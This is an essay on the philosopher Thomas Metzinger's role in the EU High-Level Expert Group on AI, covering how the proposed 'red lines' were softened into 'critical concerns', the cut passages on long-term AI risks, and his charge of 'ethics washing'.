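# Thomas Metzinger and the EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence

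## The expert group, its task and Metzinger's seat in it

Thomas Metzinger is a German philosopher known for his work on consciousness and the self. From 2018 to 2020, while he was professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz, he sat on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a 52-member body set up by the European Commission, the EU's executive, to advise it on AI. Very few of the other members were ethicists. Metzinger helped draw up "red lines" for the group's best-known document, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019. These were uses of AI that Europe would rule out in advance, whatever their benefits. The published text left out the phrase, and Metzinger described what had happened as "ethics washing", meaning roughly that ethical debate had served to hold off regulation. Without this episode, his membership would probably have drawn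 little notice outside Brussels. In an interview with the journalists Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*, however, he also called the guidelines the best document on the subject anywhere.

### Why the Commission wanted a group

In October 2017 the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet, invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission responded in April 2018 with a strategy to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure an adequate ethical and legal framework. The expert group served mainly the third aim. The most detailed account of its work comes from Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated it inside the Commission and who also defends the result. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) describes the problem as a surplus of ethics documents. Denmark,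 Finland, Britain, Germany and several international bodies had all begun their own work, and a company selling across the single market could not easily tell which principles to follow. The Commission therefore wanted one European text that gave developers guidance on what to do as well as a list of principles.

The European Commission published its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* on 9 March 2018, some weeks before the strategy itself. Members were to advise on future AI policy, propose ethics guidelines, and help run the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone. In practice, the work consisted of writing two documents: the guidelines, for people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, and the Policy and Investment Recommendations, for the EU institutions and the member states. Advice on whether Europe needed new binding law belonged in the second.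 The Commission noted in a footnote to the call that nothing the group produced would commit it to any particular follow-up. The official register, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), classes the group as "informal" and "temporary".

### Who sat on it

The call for applications allowed for at most 30 members, of three main kinds. Some would serve in a personal capacity, acting independently and in the public interest. Others would represent an interest shared by several organisations. The rest would be organisations, such as companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups, each of which would send a representative. Only applicants in the personal category had to file a declaration of interests. DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, selected members for relevant expertise and a balance of fields, and also sought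 a balance of gender, age and origin among the individual experts. Members received travel costs but no pay.

The department received nearly 500 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), and appointed 52 people, well over the planned maximum. According to Smuha, 44% of them were women, and they came from 28 countries.

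Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to Metzinger's slides of 19 March 2019, which are on the European Parliament's website. Klöver and Fanta, in an article published in English by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, also count 23 from companies, including Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, but they add lobby associations to reach an industry total of 26, half the group. They compare this with ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

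The two counts are not quite consistent. The three categories on the slides already add up to 52, so the three extra industry seats must come from academia or civil society, and Klöver and Fanta do not explain which. If they come from civil society, the figure of ten is too high, because only seven seats remain for other groups in that category. The 23 company seats are not in dispute. The disagreement is over how to class bodies such as Digitaleurope, the Brussels association of the large technology firms, which is formally a non-profit organisation but in substance represents the industry. 26 seems the better number for judging influence.

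Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, thought even a count of seats missed part of the problem. She told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP was in effect present three times, through its own AI expert, through Digitaleurope, and through the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also pointed out that the group had no academic specialist in data protection. AlgorithmWatch had also belonged to the group, until October 2018 according to a note on its website, so it is not a detached observer either.

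The number of ethicists is also uncertain, because sources differ on who counts as one. Metzinger's slides list "only 4 philosophers", and Klöver and Fanta write of four experts in ethics. *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, lists five people who work in philosophy: Mark Coeckelbergh of Vienna, Luciano Floridi of Oxford, Eric Hilgendorf of Würzburg, Aimee van Wynsberghe of Delft, and Metzinger. Hilgendorf is a professor of criminal law who also covers legal philosophy, and without him the list comes to four. But it leaves out Virginia Dignum, whom Klöver and Fanta call an ethicist. By any of these counts, ethicists held about a tenth of the seats in a group whose first task was a text on ethics.

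Smuha answers that a practical guide needed more than ethicists. Computer scientists, engineers and lawyers had to say what a principle would mean in a working system, and companies had to take part because they would be the ones applying the guidelines, voluntarily. She adds that the group adopted its texts by consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the rest. That is an accurate account of the rules, and the seat count gives her point slight support, since a simple majority would have decided any vote and 26 out of 52 is one short. But consensus also lets a determined minority keep a phrase out of a text, so four or five ethicists have no means of keeping one in when others object.

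Members who disagreed could refuse to sign and have their reasons attached in an annex, but according to Smuha, nobody did. All 52 members signed, including Metzinger. A note on the first page says that members do not necessarily agree with every sentence.

### Two working groups and nine months

The European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) record that, at the first meeting, a DG CNECT official explained how the members would divide into two working groups. The computer scientist Nozha Boujemaa chaired Working Group 1, which was responsible for the ethics guidelines. Barry O'Sullivan, also a computer scientist, led Working Group 2, which was responsible for the policy and investment recommendations. Ala-Pietilä chaired the full expert group.

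The calendar below combines Smuha's list of meetings with the Commission's notices and the timeline on Metzinger's slides.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2018 | The Commission opens the call for applications, with a deadline of 9 April |
| 14 June 2018 | The Commission announces the 52 members |
| 27 June 2018 | First meeting |
| 20 September 2018 | First workshop, in Brussels, with outside experts |
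| 8–9 October 2018 | Two-day meeting |
| 8 November 2018 | Meeting in subgroups, one of them on red lines |
| 13–14 December 2018 | Last meeting before the first draft |
| 18 December 2018 | The group publishes the draft for consultation |
| 22–23 January 2019 | Two-day meeting; member states give their views on the draft |
| 1 February 2019 | The consultation closes, with more than 500 comments |
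| February 2019 | Two meetings on the revised text |
| 18–19 March 2019 | Last meeting on the guidelines |
| 8 April 2019 | Publication of the guidelines |

The sources differ on two meeting dates, but neither difference is important. Smuha dates the first meeting to 28 June, a day later than the official notice and minutes, and her date for the second meeting in February differs by three days from the one in the slides.

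The group's short schedule limited its work. It had six months from its first meeting to produce a complete draft and three more to finish the final version, with a second report due soon after. Smuha concedes that members heavily criticised the schedule. The group had meant to test the checklist at the end of the guidelines on a few real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. Klöver and Fanta report that the group also broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018, for fear that the guidelines would not be ready, and had still not resumed it when they wrote. The second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations, nevertheless came out on 26 June 2019.

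The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (18 December 2018), hereafter the "December draft", is labelled a working document for consultation. It leaves open both the position of individual members and the wording of the final version.

### Metzinger's seat

Metzinger represented the European University Association (EUA) on the expert group. The EUA named him as its representative in *Artificial intelligence* (2018), when the December draft appeared. In an interview with a German magazine for academics, Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he described his job as speaking for the association's members, 800 universities and 37 national rectors' conferences from 48 countries. He therefore represented an organised interest, as the people from Digitaleurope and BEUC did, though his views on AI ethics were plainly his own. When the guidelines came out, the EUA welcomed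 them in its *Artificial intelligence* while Metzinger was criticising them in the press.

The magazine gives his term as 2018 to 2020, which matches both the two-year appointments in the call and the group's lifespan. The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year after the first, and the group finished in July 2020 with a revised checklist and a paper on how its recommendations might apply to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. The guidelines date from roughly the first nine months, as does nearly everything else for which people cite Metzinger's membership.

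The European Commission's *Draft agenda AI HLEG meeting 8 November* records Metzinger's assignment. It lists two first names for each subgroup, and one line reads "Red Lines (Thomas & Urs)". Urs is Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Other pairs were similarly mixed: Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, was with Pachl in the subgroup on policy and regulation. The agenda confirms what Metzinger later told journalists, that the red lines were a job within the group and not his private campaign. He also brought in outside help. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) recalls working with him late in the process on passages for the guidelines, none of which made it into the final version.

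Two of the uses that came up under this heading, social scoring and lethal autonomous weapons, recurred in everything that followed. Social scoring, or citizen scoring, means that a public authority or a company rates people's general conduct or character, with consequences for how others treat them. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

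### What the guidelines are

The guidelines run to about 40 pages and move from the abstract to the concrete, starting with the idea of trustworthy AI, which has three components. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises such AI as lawful (it respects applicable laws), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and with regard to its social setting. The December draft had only two components, the first of which combined law and ethics. The group separated them after commenters complained that the draft confused the two, and some suspected that it offered ethics in place of law.

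The first chapter takes fundamental rights as its basis and derives four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", which is roughly the demand that people be able to understand how a system works and why it decided as it did. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make their own decisions and keep control of the system
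- safety and technical robustness
- privacy, along with sound management of data
- transparency
- fairness, which includes diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The third chapter is the assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions a developer can ask about a particular system. For example, respect for human autonomy leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight, which leads to questions about what control people have over the system in use. The list was still unfinished in April 2019. Companies and others tried it out between June and December of that year, and the group published the final version, called ALTAI, in July 2020.

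The group's guidelines have no legal force. A Commission expert group cannot make binding rules, and the Commission had asked this one for voluntary guidelines from the start. A company that ignores them faces no penalty, though it must still obey existing law, including data protection law. Smuha quotes a passage from the guidelines stating that they are not meant to replace current or future laws or policies, or to discourage new ones.

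A short section after the three chapters gives examples of opportunities that AI offers. It also gives examples under the heading "critical concerns", including AI systems that conceal what they are, the tracking of individuals, and lethal autonomous weapon systems. The guidelines advise readers to consider such uses carefully but do not forbid them.

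## The red lines Metzinger proposed and what the published texts say

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann of Zalando were to define values that are not negotiable, and things that Europe should definitely not do with AI. The two men held several workshops and came back with a number of uses that they wanted to put off limits. Klöver and Fanta give four examples:

- research on autonomous weapon systems
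- citizen scoring, as in China
- automated identification of people through facial recognition
- AI systems that operate in disguise ("covert AI" in the group's texts)

These were labels more than finished rules. A ban on facial identification, for example, would have to specify whether it covers phones that unlock when they recognise their owner. A ban on weapons research would have to distinguish it from ordinary work on drones or image recognition. But the principle was clear enough that a red line allows no trade-offs, whereas under most of the guidelines a developer looks for a risk, reduces it and records any trade-off. A city could not, for instance, justify identifying everyone who walked through its railway stations by showing that this had helped it catch thieves.

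### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

An early version of the guidelines did contain such a list. The law firm Freshfields, which took part in the group's workshops, reports that a leaked draft had a passage headed "Red Lines for the application of AI", with examples of uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". When the AI HLEG published the December draft, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". All four subjects that Klöver and Fanta mention appear under it, but the text now says that these uses "may raise specific concerns" and that readers should consider a balance between what can and what should be done with AI.

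The group explained the reason in a note at the top of the section. It wrote that the subject had led to "lively discussions" and that members "did not reach agreement" on how far these uses were a cause for concern, so in December they had not settled even this weaker claim. The group asked the public for comments and warned that it might shorten the list later.

The heading for the red lines had already changed by 18 December 2018, before the consultation opened. The members made that decision among themselves, and neither the public comments nor the revisions of February and March 2019 can explain it. Klöver and Fanta report that industry members pushed for the removal of the term, and that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Accounts from April 2019 can give the impression that the red lines were dropped at the last moment.

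In his slides of 19 March, Metzinger (2019) still listed red lines among what the guidelines were supposed to cover, along with intent, implementation and use cases. Directly below, he noted that there were no non-negotiable red lines "any more".

### What changed between December and April

In the December draft, the critical concerns come at the end of Chapter I, right after the ethical principles. The group later moved them to the separate section after the three chapters and removed the note about the members' disagreement. The table compares the passages.

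| Subject | December draft | Final guidelines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | The default assumption is that people have not consented | Use "must be clearly warranted in existing law"; consent is one possible legal basis | Stronger on legality, weaker on consent |
| Covert AI | A human "always has to know" whether the other party is a machine | Human beings "should always know" | Slightly weaker |
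| Citizen scoring | Warns about scoring by public authorities; elsewhere, government should "never" do it systematically | Warns about "public authorities or private actors"; the sentence with "never" is gone | Wider, but without the prohibition |
| Autonomous weapons | Backs the European Parliament's resolution; adds that such weapons can reduce collateral damage | Backs the same resolution; has no such remark | Stronger in one respect |
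| Longer-term concerns | Names three, with a footnote on each | A short general paragraph; one footnote with the names | Much weaker |

In the December passage, titled "Identification without Consent", the group observed that people on the internet agree to things without thinking about them. It concluded that there was an ethical obligation to invent new ways for citizens to give "verified consent" to automatic identification. Until then, the default was that they had not consented. The final version still demands meaningful consent, but only where consent is the legal basis. This weakens the protection, because police use of facial recognition would normally rest on another basis.

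The December draft accepted two kinds of justification, existing law "or the protection of core values". The final text drops the second, which was so vague that almost any security agency could have relied on it. The group also added that Europe needs to define clearly "if, when and how" AI may identify people automatically, and the word "if" at least leaves open the possibility of a ban.

In both versions, the group lists face recognition, lie detection and the assessment of personality from tiny facial movements as methods of identification. The last two are used to guess what a person is thinking or is like, rather than to establish who the person is. This raises different problems, including whether the guesses are accurate. A red line against "identification" might not have covered these uses.

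**Covert AI.** The change from "has to" to "should" matters little because the document is not binding. The cuts to the reasoning were larger. In December the group warned that without disclosure, people who control AI might be able to manipulate others "on an unprecedented scale", and it classed androids, robots built to look as human as possible, as potentially covert systems. The final text omits both statements, though it still recommends a careful ethical assessment of human-like robots. The December draft also drew on Metzinger's own research. It supports its remarks about people who confuse machines with humans by citing a code of conduct for virtual reality that he wrote with Michael Madary.

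Both versions contain the same loophole. Developers should either make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system or enable them to ask and check, so a telephone service could comply by staying silent until a caller asks. The final guidelines partly make up for this in Chapter II, where the transparency requirement includes a right to be informed and a rule that AI systems should not represent themselves as humans. The December draft already had a similar right under the principle of autonomy.

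**Citizen scoring.** In December the group warned about public authorities using "normative" scoring, which is a general judgement of someone's moral personality or integrity, as opposed to a school mark or penalty points on a driving licence. In the final version, it extended the warning to private actors, such as a company that rates its customers' character. It also added that any form of citizen scoring can endanger autonomy and non-discrimination, and that scoring needs a clear justification and proportionate, fair measures.

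The December draft calls normative scoring especially dangerous when it departs from fundamental rights, *or* when it is disproportionate and has no clearly stated legitimate purpose. The final version changes only one word in these conditions, replacing "or" with "and". Read strictly, this means a scheme has to fail every test to count as especially dangerous. I doubt this matters much, because the clause begins with "especially", so the general warning applies either way. Courts in the EU also treat disproportionate interference with a fundamental right as a violation of that right, so a scheme that failed one test would usually fail the other.

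The right to opt out changed more. In the December draft, developers were to build in an opt-out whenever a limited form of scoring was used. In the final text, they should do so where fundamental rights require it. The group also added that opting out should not harm anyone who does so, and that people without an opt-out need a way to challenge and correct their scores. The second addition is useful for people such as school pupils, who usually can't opt out of being marked.

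The largest loss is the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government," which appears among the fundamental rights in Chapter I of the December draft. It has no exceptions and doesn't mention balance, so it is effectively a red line. It doesn't fit well with the milder passage on scoring a few pages later, which suggests that different members wrote the two and nobody reconciled them. The final guidelines follow the milder passage. Their paragraph on citizens' rights contains only a general statement that AI could affect those rights negatively and that they need protection.

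**Autonomous weapons.** Weapons and scoring were among the most controversial subjects after the first draft, Petitjean reported in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, written for the Brussels news agency Agence Europe just before the final text came out. Metzinger later told Forschung & Lehre that some members thought Europe should stay out of a military AI race. Many wanted the text to include restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments.

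In both published versions, the group warns of an uncontrollable arms race and of military situations in which people give up almost all control. The December draft also notes that autonomous weapons can reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children. The final text omits that sentence and contains no other argument in favour of such weapons.

More importantly, both versions endorse the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018, which the group describes as a call for a common, legally binding position on questions such as human control and accountability. This understates the resolution. Petitjean reports that the Parliament wanted both a common EU position and an internationally negotiated, legally binding instrument to *ban* these weapons. So the expert group did support a prohibition, though only a reader who knew the resolution would notice. Perhaps this indirect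 wording allowed members who disagreed about weapons to sign the same paragraph. The endorsement still falls short of the red line that Klöver and Fanta describe, which also covered research.

### Whether anything non-negotiable remained

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that there were "no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". Taken literally, this is wrong. In Chapter I of the final guidelines, the group discusses conflicts between the principles, such as predictive policing, which may prevent harm but may also restrict people's liberty. It writes there that certain fundamental rights, and the principles connected with them, are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and gives human dignity as its example. It also accepts that some conflicts have no ethically acceptable solution. In Chapter II, under accountability, it concludes that a developer facing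 such a conflict should not go ahead with the system in its current form.

The equivalent passage in the December draft is weaker. The AI HLEG wrote that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs", and suggested going back to the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights and having an ethics expert on hand. This passage became firmer between December and April, which is evidence against the view that the text was steadily diluted.

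Metzinger knew about the change. In his slides, just below the point about the missing red lines, he wrote that there "CAN be situations in which no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available", which is very close to the wording of the final text. The slides are a better guide to his position than his remark to the journalists. In them he complains that the guidelines have no real normative substance "on the level of concrete recommendations", and gives red lines as his example.

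In that form the complaint is largely right. An absolute right and a red line both rule out balancing, but only a red line specifies which uses of AI are prohibited. The guidelines say that nobody may trade away human dignity, but they don't say whether a particular facial recognition network or scoring scheme violates it. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the organisation that wants to use a system usually decides that for itself, which a red line would prevent.

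There is a case for the group's use of principles, but alongside a list of banned uses rather than instead of one. A principle can cover technologies that nobody had thought of in 2019, while a list becomes outdated and invites arguments over definitions. The December draft also notes that our understanding of rules changes over time. The leaked draft shows that the group had at one stage planned to have both principles and a list.

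### The dispute over long-term risks

Metzinger also lost an argument about dangers from AI systems that did not yet exist. The December draft has a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns". In a note above it, worded more strongly than the note for the whole section, the AI HLEG called the subject "highly controversial" among its members.

The group began the subsection by granting that all AI of the time was domain-specific, meaning that each system could do only a narrow range of tasks. That was a fair description in 2018 but no longer is. The group then argued that the scenarios might be very unlikely but could still deserve attention because the harm could be very great. It therefore proposed to keep considering them and to spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. It named three scenarios and explained each in a footnote.

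Of the footnotes, the one on artificial consciousness is closest to Metzinger's own field. It says that no theory of consciousness is widely accepted. The group warned that if machines could nevertheless have subjective experiences, people might create large amounts of suffering in "self-conscious non-biological carrier systems", and some future systems might need rights. The main text places these possibilities in the very distant future, but the footnote adds that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared that they aimed to build artificial consciousness.

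The next footnote defines an artificial moral agent as a system that reaches its own normative judgements and acts on them. The worry is that such a system makes it harder to hold any human being accountable for what it does, and that people may lose some of their power to decide for themselves.

The last of the three is artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. Such a system could develop a more powerful successor, which could develop another, and so on. Even if the designers had carefully built human values into the first system, nothing would guarantee that those values survived each step. The group stressed that this did not apply to existing systems, including those that learn gradually from experience.

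One weakness of the argument is that it is hard to assess risks without probabilities. In the same subsection, the group mentions "black swans", rare events with a large impact, and says in a footnote that science cannot compute their probability. A sceptical member could reasonably have asked how anyone would weigh these scenarios against, say, discrimination in hiring software. But the proposal was modest, since it forbade nothing and mainly asked for more research.

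According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi still threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in the document. Their article draws on interviews with Metzinger and other members but includes no comment from Dignum or Floridi, so it gives only one side of the dispute. It also gives little explanation for the threat beyond that the subject went too far for them. If the report is accurate, the threat would have carried weight. The five ethical principles in the December draft come from the AI4People project's paper, which has Floridi as first author and Dignum as a co-author, and the group would have had some difficulty explaining why they had left. It would also mean that the opposition on this subject came at least partly from fellow ethicists, whereas Metzinger and Pachl blame industry for the loss of the red lines.

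Metzinger may have tried to keep the subject under discussion with the late passages that he and Olle Haggstrom drafted. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, doesn't say what the passages were about, but they probably covered this subject, because he has written a good deal about the risks of advanced AI.

The final guidelines keep a paragraph on longer-term concerns. The group repeats that a risk-based approach should take these concerns into account, mentions unknown unknowns and black swans again, and calls for regular assessments. The main text no longer names the concerns. A footnote lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence among the examples some people would give, and adds that many others consider them unrealistic. The group removed the explanations it gave in December, including the warning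 about suffering.

The cut was severe, but some accounts overstate it. Klöver and Fanta write that the section "disappeared completely". They quote the surviving footnote in their next paragraph, but overlook the paragraph of the guidelines to which it belongs. Metzinger made a similar claim in an opinion piece for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he says that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". Haggstrom quotes a more accurate line from the same piece, which says that the group had destroyed the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks. A developer who read the surviving paragraph without its footnote would learn that there was something to assess regularly, but not what it might be.

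## Ethics washing or a workable compromise

Metzinger made his charge of "ethics washing" before the guidelines were public. His slides on the European Parliament's website are dated 19 March 2019, the second day of the group's last meeting on the text. They define the term as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace policy making or regulation. He repeated the charge in Der Tagesspiegel when the guidelines came out, and again that month in a talk to university leaders in Paris. Two people who had worked on the guidelines with him answered criticism of this kind in print.

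### Metzinger's case

Under Metzinger's definition, a discussion of AI ethics counts as ethics washing if somebody keeps it going to hold off legislation, however thoughtful the discussion is. He was thinking mainly of companies. Klöver and Fanta report his view that the longer the debate lasts, the longer it takes for laws to disrupt a company's business model. He added that politicians sometimes do the same, which is relevant here because a public authority had convened the expert group.

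Metzinger's example in Paris was Facebook, which had given the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics research centre. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said that nobody believed the initiative was sincere and that the university had damaged its reputation. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that the centre had no obligation to Facebook, and that in ethics the outcome counts even if the company's motives are open to question. One could defend the guidelines in the same way, but in April 2019 nobody yet knew what they would lead to.

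Metzinger also attacked the text of the guidelines. In the extracts from his article at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they gloss over difficult problems with rhetoric. His example is explainability. In the slides he complains that the group covered up this unsolved problem with words such as "traceability" and "auditability". A system can be traceable and auditable without being explainable. For example, a bank may be able to trace which data and model version led it to refuse a loan, and let an auditor inspect the records, while nobody can tell the applicant why the model reached that result. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at TU Vienna who worked on the guidelines, told Klöver and Fanta that the work had shown above all how much research explainability still needs.

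Metzinger instead wanted rules that are binding, enforceable and backed by "the legitimacy of a full democratic process". The last condition is the most demanding. No expert group could meet it, even one made up entirely of ethicists, because a Commission department, rather than voters, had chosen the members.

Metzinger nevertheless praised the guidelines. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he calls the result both a compromise he is not proud of and the best text in the world on the subject, and then asks, "How does it fit together?" His praise was partly relative, since he thought the United States and China had nothing comparable. He also judged the layers of the text separately. In a passage that Haggstrom quotes, he calls the legal anchoring in European fundamental values "excellent" and the selection of abstract principles "at least acceptable", and complains only about the handling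 of long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

His definition also allows for both judgements. A good text can serve as an excuse for delay, probably a better one than a bad text, since a government can cite it with more confidence. His statements are harder to reconcile in tone. In March he listed the guidelines as "an excellent first step", but three weeks later he called them lukewarm. The first remark comes from slides that balance good news against bad, and the second from a newspaper article written to provoke.

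### The defenders' reply

Smuha considers criticism of the guidelines' non-binding nature "misplaced or, at the very least, wrongly addressed", since the Commission had set the group's task. She adds that the critics make the same mistake they accuse others of, because they treat ethics and law as substitutes. Looking only at the guidelines, she argues, ignores the many EU laws that already apply to AI, the regular reviews of those laws, and the fact that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. She also reports that the group took the suspicion seriously enough to set up a small legal task force, which went through the draft to remove anything that might suggest ethics could replace law.

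Smuha's best evidence is the group's second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019. In it, the group called on the Commission to explore binding regulation for the "critical concerns", and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that can significantly affect people's lives. Smuha wrote after this report came out, whereas Metzinger had made his charge about fourteen weeks before it. A group that existed to prevent regulation is unlikely to have asked for it so soon. But the group asked the Commission only to "explore" binding regulation, and under Metzinger's definition, delaying regulation is enough to count as ethics washing. The group's long break from discussing legislation suited companies that wanted no new law, though the reported reason for the break was the deadline for the guidelines.

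Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who was also a member, replied more directly. His *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* cites Metzinger's article among the criticisms he means to counter. He grants that the guidelines are not very original, but thinks originality would have been a little worrying after half a century of discussion. He thinks their value is as a common benchmark. More than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, and an authoritative European text makes it harder for a company to pick whichever one suits what it is already doing.

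Floridi also argues that ethics can guide people who already obey the law. For example, the law may not require an engineer to design a heating algorithm that limits environmental damage, but ethics can recommend it. He writes that regulation may sometimes come too early or stifle useful innovation. Metzinger, by contrast, thought that AI already needed binding rules.

Two industry associations were pleased with the guidelines, and neither mentioned red lines in its statement. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, calls the result a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had produced it. She particularly welcomes the trial of the assessment list as a way to avoid unforeseen consequences of policy making. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) praises the "high level and constructive approach" in *EU Expert Group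 Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Consumer and rights groups also supported the text, so this applause does not prove that it was harmless. In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step but needs to be transformed into* (2019), three member organisations (BEUC, the consumer body ANEC and the digital rights group Access Now) back the guidelines but insist that they can only be a first step. Ursula Pachl of BEUC was blunter, telling Klöver and Fanta that voluntary rules were "far too little". She wanted the debate to be about legislation, including who is liable when several companies have built a product together and how consumers can challenge an automated decision.

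Klöver and Fanta's otherwise critical article gives the defenders some support on the charge of vagueness. It found the guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes, and it mentions the advice to assess a technology's effects on fundamental rights before anyone develops it. The group was fairly precise about how to examine a system, but Metzinger's word "vague" fits what it wrote about which systems to refuse.

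### Who removed the red lines

Metzinger and Pachl both blamed industry when they spoke to Klöver and Fanta. Pachl also blamed Bonefeld-Dahl by name, saying that Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure that AI came off particularly well in the text and that "red lines" disappeared from it. Bonefeld-Dahl did not want to comment, which means little either way, since lobbyists often decline to discuss confidential talks.

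Industry had the access it would have needed. It held up to half the seats and had people in drafting roles. By her own account, Bonefeld-Dahl was co-rapporteur for the assessment list. She and Pachl were also jointly responsible for drafting proposals for the second report. SAP's three links to the group show only that the company was well placed. Neither Metzinger nor Pachl is on record as saying that SAP's own expert or the group's chair argued against red lines.

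A third insider, group member Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now, supports the general picture. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, she and Daniel Leufer write that the group's composition gave "out-sized influence to industry concerns". They wrongly call business representatives a majority, and they do not say who struck out which words. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha in the same law journal, the lawyer Molavi Vasse'i (2019) tells the story of the red lines at more length but takes it from Metzinger, so her account shouldn't count as independent evidence.

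Some evidence also complicates the story of industry against ethics. Metzinger's partner in drawing up the red lines, Urs Bergmann, worked for Zalando, so industry was not all on one side. Two ethicists, Floridi and Virginia Dignum, reportedly led the opposition on long-term risks. Smuha writes in a footnote that on the most controversial points, the divisions between members often did not follow the stakeholder groups at all. Her examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence, the idea that AI should do good. She doesn't mention red lines there, and "often" leaves room for exceptions, so her footnote counts more against the general story than against Pachl's account.

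The ethicists were also not entirely separate from industry. Floridi disclosed in his article that Google Europe had funded some of his research through academic grants and that Google was a member of the group. The investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* describes extensive funding ties between technology companies and many of the experts who advised the EU, including Floridi. These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that money shaped his view of long-term risks, which many researchers rejected at the time.

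Industry members probably led the push against the phrase "red lines". Two insiders say so, one of them gives a name, and nobody has offered a different account of that change. Since the group worked by consensus, the opponents did not need a majority. It is much less certain that industry members acted alone. For instance, some members wanted to leave military questions to national governments, and they would have had their own reason to resist a red line on weapons.

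Academic research is of limited help with this question. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* looks for signs of "corporate capture", in which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people. The researchers found 249 cases in 100 articles, but the articles concern the negotiations on the AI Act and three international summits between 2023 and 2025. The findings can make industry pressure in 2018 seem more plausible, but they are not evidence of it.

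In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) closely read the expert group's published texts but did not study its negotiations. They conclude that industry's interests dominate the guidelines even where ethics seems to come first. They give three reasons. First, the group treats ethics as a kind of fire extinguisher, to be used after innovation has caused harm. Second, it discusses conflicts between ethical principles but not between ethics and profit. Third, it addresses the assessment list to a "you" who can only be a manager, since an ordinary user of an AI system has no data sets to check.

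The second reason is the most convincing. When Amazon's hiring software turned out to be biased against women, they argue, the conflict was between fairness and cheap screening of applications, and the guidelines have no section on conflicts of that kind. Their first reason goes too far. They write that whether to pursue an AI project at all was not open for discussion, but the group did say that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. More importantly, a text can favour industry without industry having dictated it, because authors who want companies to follow voluntary advice have to write it for managers.

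### Whether ethical guidelines should forbid anything

Much of the argument about red lines conflates the demand that the rules be binding with the demand that some of them be absolute. Smuha's reply about the mandate answers only the first. A voluntary text can still contain absolute prohibitions, as a doctor's code of conduct may do without being a law. The December draft had contained such a prohibition on scoring by governments.

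Floridi's own account of ethics also leaves room for a list of prohibitions. He writes that ethics may recommend against doing something the law permits, such as leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, without supervision or explanation. If nothing could outweigh that recommendation, it would amount to a red line. His objection would have to be that a particular ban is premature or badly drawn, which would need to be settled case by case.

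Access Now makes the strongest argument for absolute limits. It warns that people can write off the violation of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights must be respected in all circumstances. It therefore asked the Commission to set Europe's red lines. Molavi Vasse’i also prefers human rights to a new set of ethical principles, partly because human rights lawyers have established methods for resolving conflicts between rights. Those methods are a good reason to base the guidelines on rights, as the group did, but they also show that many rights allow balancing. A red line therefore needs a further argument that a particular use is wrong in every case.

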